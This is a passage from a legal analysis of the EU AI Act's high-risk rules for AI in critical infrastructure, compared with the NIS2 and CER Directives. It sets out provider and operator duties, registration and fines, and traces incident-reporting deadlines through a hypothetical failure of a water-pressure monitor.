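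The draft guidelines give no example of an AI system that controls voltage or frequency. But they classify as high-risk an anomaly detector that only supports human decisions on grid stability, so it would be odd to exempt a system that directly controls voltage.

### The case for a narrow reading

In its July 2025 consultation response, the electricity association Eurelectric asked the Commission to limit high-risk status to AI systems that directly affect safety components in electricity supply, and to exclude supportive or peripheral algorithms. It repeated the request that November in its *Response to the Strategic Roadmap for digitalisation and AI* (2025), arguing that Recital 55 was originally meant to set a narrower scope.

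The case for a narrow reading goes beyond the industry's interest in lower costs. Almost any software in a control room could contribute to an accident if enough other things went wrong, so a failure test that doesn't require a direct link to the accident would cover nearly all of it. Legislators said in 2026 that they wanted to avoid that kind of overreach. A broad reading could also make infrastructure less safe if operators gave up extra warning systems to avoid the duties of Chapter III.

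The transmission system operators put more weight on safety. Their European association, ENTSO-E (2025), calls grid operations safety-critical and asks for AI safety standards tailored to critical infrastructure and for clear liability rules for AI tools in control rooms. This position makes it harder to describe control-room AI in general as peripheral, though it is not an argument for a broad definition of "safety component".

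The narrow reading is persuasive for forecasts and analyses that can cause harm only after several further steps. It is much weaker for software that controls equipment, because one error can injure someone before anybody can intervene. Article 6(1b) covers that software regardless of what its provider calls it.

The draft may not change much on this point. According to the Commission's consultation text, as reproduced by the software industry association BSA, the draft already takes the changed definition into account. The draft explains safety functions in almost the same terms as the amendment, but it quotes the old Article 3(14), and its part on critical infrastructure does not discuss the rule that became Article 6(1b). A provider whose control software matches none of the six functions should therefore still analyse how the software can fail and who could be hurt. The Commission names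 the system's architecture and its failure modes and effects as the key evidence for the failure test.

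## What providers and operators must do under the three laws

The AI Act places most duties for a point 2 system on the provider. The infrastructure operator, as deployer, has fewer duties, which concern how it uses the system. Both sets of duties start on 2 December 2027. The operator's duties under NIS2 and the CER Directive apply in addition.

### The provider's duties

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system, and Article 17 those for the provider's own organisation. For a vendor of AI pressure monitors for water networks, the amended text in Osborne Clarke's version amounts to the following:

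- Risk management (Article 9): the vendor identifies foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduces them through design, and repeats this throughout the system's life. It tests the monitor before sale against thresholds it has set in advance.
- Data (Article 10): the training and test data must suit the place of use. A monitor trained on a flat city network may misjudge pressures in a mountain valley.
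- Documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12): the vendor writes the technical documentation before the sale and keeps it for ten years. The monitor must record events automatically.
- Instructions (Article 13): these state how accurate the monitor is, and which circumstances make it less accurate or dangerous.
- Human oversight (Article 14): staff must be able to understand the monitor's output, override it and stop the system in a safe state.
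- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): the monitor must withstand faults and attacks, including manipulated training data.
- Quality management (Article 17): written procedures cover design, testing, data, incident reports and the responsibilities of staff.

The requirement of a safe stop is harder to apply to monitors than to machines such as presses, which are harmless once stopped. Stopping a pressure monitor leaves the network unwatched, so the vendor will have to define a safe state that includes a replacement, such as conventional alarms.

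Under Article 43(2), providers of point 2 systems assess their own compliance, without a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a state). They then sign an EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. Providers of biometric systems must use a notified body if no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, but providers of point 2 systems assess themselves even then. The first outsider to examine a gas-safety system may therefore be an official investigating an accident. The Commission can adopt a delegated act to require notified bodies for point 2 systems, but must consider whether there are enough of them.

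A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after the sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. For exceptional reasons, including the protection of key infrastructure, Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority allow a system into use before the assessment is complete, but the authority must still conclude that the system meets the requirements.

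If a system also falls under Section A of Annex I, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment in a gas station, the AI Act's requirements become part of the assessment under the product legislation. That assessment may involve a notified body, but under the 2026 amendment a manufacturer does not need one merely because the product contains high-risk AI (European Union).

### Registration and the fundamental rights exemption

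Providers of most Annex III systems must register them in an EU database that is largely public. Under Article 49, providers of point 2 systems must instead register them "at national level", probably because a public list of the systems that protect water and electricity networks could help an attacker.

The one-sentence provision does not specify who must register, what information they must give or whether the national register is public. Article 16 does not settle these questions, because it only requires providers to comply with Article 49(1), which exempts point 2. Providers will have to wait for national rules.

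Two other provisions fit badly with the exemption. Article 26(8) prohibits public authorities from using a high-risk system that they find is missing from the EU database. Read literally, this would stop a municipal waterworks from using any point 2 system, which the legislators almost certainly did not intend. Article 49(2) requires providers who rely on the Article 6(3) filter to register the system in the EU database, with no exception for point 2. A minor tool that the filter excludes from the high-risk category would therefore appear in the EU database, while a high-risk safety system at the same site would not.

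Systems under point 2 are also exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which public bodies and private providers of public services must otherwise carry out before using an Annex III system. The exemption makes sense for a pressure sensor but less so for cameras around a substation, which the Commission's draft guidelines also place under point 2. The operator may still need a data protection impact assessment for the cameras, and Article 26(9) requires it to use the provider's instructions when preparing one.

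### The operator's duties as deployer

Article 26 requires a deployer to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and representative. For a water utility, this would mean maintaining and calibrating the sensors that supply data to the system. The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at the workplace.

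The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Suspending a safety component can itself be dangerous. A utility should therefore have a fallback ready before it installs such a component, or it may have to choose between breaking the rule and running the network without a warning system.

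When an operator becomes the provider by repurposing a tool, the amended Article 25 requires the original vendor to supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless the vendor clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system. Operators should check for such a restriction before they adapt the software.

### The three laws compared

| | AI Act, point 2 | NIS2 Directive | CER Directive |
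|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Health, safety and fundamental rights against risks from an AI system | Network and information systems | The provision of essential services |
| Whom it binds | Provider and deployer of the system | Essential and important entities | Critical entities |
| Risk assessment | By the provider, for each system, throughout its life (Article 9) | By the entity, for its network and information systems (Article 21) | By the entity, for natural and man-made risks, within nine months of notification and then at least every four years (Article 12) |
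| Security measures | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of the system (Article 15) | At least ten kinds, including incident handling, backups, supply-chain security and access control (Article 21) | Physical protection, crisis response, recovery and staff security, set out in a resilience plan (Article 13) |
| Supervisor | National market surveillance authority | National NIS2 authority | National CER authority |
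| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | At least €10 million or 2% for essential entities, €7 million or 1.4% for important ones | No EU figure; set by national law |

The higher of the two amounts applies under both the AI Act and NIS2, except that the AI Act uses the lower one for small and medium-sized companies and, since the 2026 amendment, for small mid-caps. States may set their maximum fines above the NIS2 figures but not below them. Under the AI Act, each state also decides how far it fines public authorities, which matters because many utilities are municipal.

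The AI Act's €15 million maximum fine applies to breaches of providers' duties under Article 16 and deployers' duties under Article 26, among others, but not to breaches of Article 73, which covers the reporting of serious incidents. A provider that fails to report a serious incident therefore faces whatever penalty national law provides, unless the authority can also show a breach of Article 16, for instance because the provider had no reporting procedure.

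National authorities supervise AI systems under point 2, even when the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose AI model it runs on. The 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for many such systems but excluded those under point 2. The national authority has full access to a provider's documentation and data sets. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

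Under the CER Directive, a critical entity must finish its risk assessment within nine months of the state notifying it, and meet its remaining duties from ten months after the notice. For a utility notified on 17 August 2026, those dates would be 17 May and 17 June 2027.

Article 8 of the CER Directive exempts operators of digital infrastructure from Articles 12, 13 and 15 and from the rules on supervision and penalties, though member states may keep stricter rules. NIS2 applies instead, and it also requires these operators to protect the physical environment of their network and information systems, so the operator of a data centre must consider fire and flooding as well as hacking.

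### Where compliance work can be reused

The clearest overlap is in cybersecurity. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Under the new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets these requirements under that regulation's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. According to Recital 19 of the 2026 amendment, this applies only to the extent that the declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers the Article 15 requirements.

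The presumption does not extend to accuracy or robustness. A pressure monitor can be secure against hackers and still miss a dangerous surge. The presumption also does not help a utility that builds a monitor only for its own use, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products that companies place on the market. The main duties under that regulation apply only from 11 December 2027, nine days after those for point 2.

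Providers may combine risk management under the AI Act with procedures that other EU laws require, and operators may use existing assessments to meet the CER Directive. A vendor's instructions and test results also help a utility assess its suppliers under NIS2. But none of the three assessments replaces the others. For example, excellent network security does not show that a utility's monitor works, and the vendor's file on the monitor does not cover what would happen to the town if a flood destroyed the pumping station.

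### A failed pressure monitor, hour by hour

Suppose a water utility has bought an AI pressure monitor from a vendor. The utility is a critical entity, so NIS2 also applies to it. At 6:00 on Tuesday 7 March 2028, the monitor misses a surge, a main bursts and floods a street, and 40,000 households lose water. Staff notice at 6:30, isolate the pipe and switch to manual gauges. At 9:00, an engineer compares the gauges with the monitor's logs, finds that the monitor was wrong and calls the vendor.

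| Latest time | Who reports | What and to whom | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 March, 6:30 | Utility | Early warning, including any suspicion of an attack, to the national incident response team or NIS2 authority | NIS2, Article 23 |
| Wednesday 8 March, 6:30 | Utility | Initial notification to the CER authority | CER, Article 15 |
| Wednesday 8 March, 9:00 | Utility | Serious incident: first to the vendor, then to any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority | AI Act, Article 26(5), with "immediately" read as 24 hours |
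| Thursday 9 March | Vendor | Report to the market surveillance authority, if the disruption is serious and irreversible | AI Act, Article 73(3) |
| Friday 10 March, 6:30 | Utility | Fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact, to the same body as the early warning | NIS2, Article 23 |
| 17 March | Vendor | Report to the market surveillance authority, if someone died | AI Act, Article 73(4) |
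| 22 March | Vendor | Report to the market surveillance authority on any other serious incident | AI Act, Article 73(2) |
| 8 April | Utility | Detailed report to the CER authority | CER, Article 15 |
| 10 April | Utility | Final report under NIS2 | NIS2, Article 23 |

The April dates assume that the utility sends the earlier notices at their deadlines. The 24-hour reading of "immediately" comes from the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, as Taylor Wessing (2025) describes it. The Act does not specify a number of hours.

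For critical infrastructure, the two-day deadline covers only disruptions that are "serious and irreversible", a definition the European Commission's draft guidance (2025) repeats from the Act. If a crew replaces the pipe and the water is back by evening, the disruption was serious but hardly irreversible. The vendor would still have to report within 15 days, because the flood seriously damaged property. If the monitor had instead shut down the pumps by mistake, causing a day without water but no damage or injuries, there might be no serious incident under the AI Act, but the utility would still have to report under the CER Directive.

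The Act also leaves unclear when the vendor's two days begin. Under Article 73, they start when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. "The deployer" here most naturally means one that reports in the provider's place because it cannot reach the provider. A stricter authority could start the count when the utility becomes aware, which would leave the vendor one day if the utility took 24 hours to call. The Act allows an incomplete first report, so a vendor in doubt should send one within two days of the accident.

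Some monitor failures may not count as incidents under NIS2, which defines an incident as an event that compromises data, or services that depend on network and information systems. A crashed monitor clearly fits this definition, but one that ran normally and misjudged the pressure may not. The utility will rarely know within 24 hours which of these happened, so it should send the early warning anyway.

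The vendor must investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the monitor in a way that could affect a later search for the cause, even to fix the fault quickly for other customers. The market surveillance authority has seven days from the vendor's report to take appropriate measures.

### When an equivalent duty replaces the report

Article 73(9) is meant to prevent duplicate reports. If the provider of an Annex III system is subject to EU rules with "equivalent" reporting obligations, it has to report only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* says the draft guidance applies this limit to whole sectors, including critical infrastructure under NIS2. Taylor Wessing also lists the CER Directive.

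The Act's wording supports a narrower exemption, because the exemption depends on whether equivalent rules bind the provider. In the example, NIS2 and the CER Directive bind the utility, but the provider is the vendor. Unless equivalent rules bind the vendor too, it must send the full report. This reading is also more sensible, because the vendor knows which other utilities use the same monitor, and the utility's NIS2 notice goes to a cybersecurity authority that may have no power over the product. If the utility had built the monitor itself, it would be the provider and could rely on the exemption.

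The Act does not define "equivalent". A sensible test would be whether the other law requires a report of the same event, about as quickly, to an authority that can act on it. The CER Directive comes close to meeting this test for interrupted supplies, and its 24-hour deadline is shorter than the AI Act's. But the Directive does not cover a burst main that injures a passer-by without significantly disrupting the supply. If equivalence is judged for the law as a whole, nobody would have to report that injury under either law when the utility is also the provider of the AI system. Comparing the duties incident by incident would avoid this gap.

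Some vendors have their own reporting duties as manufacturers of products with digital elements. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in those products, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. That duty is hard to call equivalent where the monitor failed without any security problem.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September, and the consultation closed in November (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73*, 2025). There was no sign of a final version by early December 2026, so a vendor should not rely on the draft to justify skipping a report.

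### The proposed single entry point and changes to NIS2

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run. A utility could use it for notifications under both NIS2 and the CER Directive. The 2026 amendment came from the same package, but it does not include the entry point and leaves Article 73 unchanged. Reports under the AI Act may therefore stay separate even if the entry point opens.

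In January 2026 the Commission also proposed amending NIS2, mainly to clarify its scope and reduce the burden on smaller companies. The Parliament and the Council must agree to both proposals. An operator writing its incident procedure should check their progress, but has to plan for separate reports until new rules apply.

### Systems already in use

Many control rooms will still contain older AI systems in December 2027. Article 111(2) exempts them unless their design changes significantly after that. The exemption covers deployers as well as providers, so a utility using such a system has no Article 26 duties for it. NIS2 and the CER Directive apply to the utility regardless of the system's age.

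The exemption applies to a product model rather than to individual units. According to Recital 39 of the amendment, a vendor that lawfully sold one unit before the date may keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A utility could therefore buy a pressure monitor in 2029 that nobody has assessed under the AI Act. A utility that wants a compliant one should ask for it in the tender.

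Vendors thus have a reason to leave old designs alone, even where a redesign would make them safer. The Act doesn't define a "significant" change of design. A routine security patch should not count, but retraining the model on new data could if it changes how the monitor generates its warnings. Vendors should record what each update changes, since they may have to show years later that the design stayed the same.

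Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The Act applies this deadline to systems "intended to be used" by public authorities, although McCann FitzGerald describes it as covering systems that authorities use. A vendor that markets its monitor to municipal waterworks should therefore expect the deadline to apply. It is less clear whether the deadline covers a city-owned company run under private law, because the Act does not define "public authorities" for this purpose. Such a company would be safer planning for 2030.
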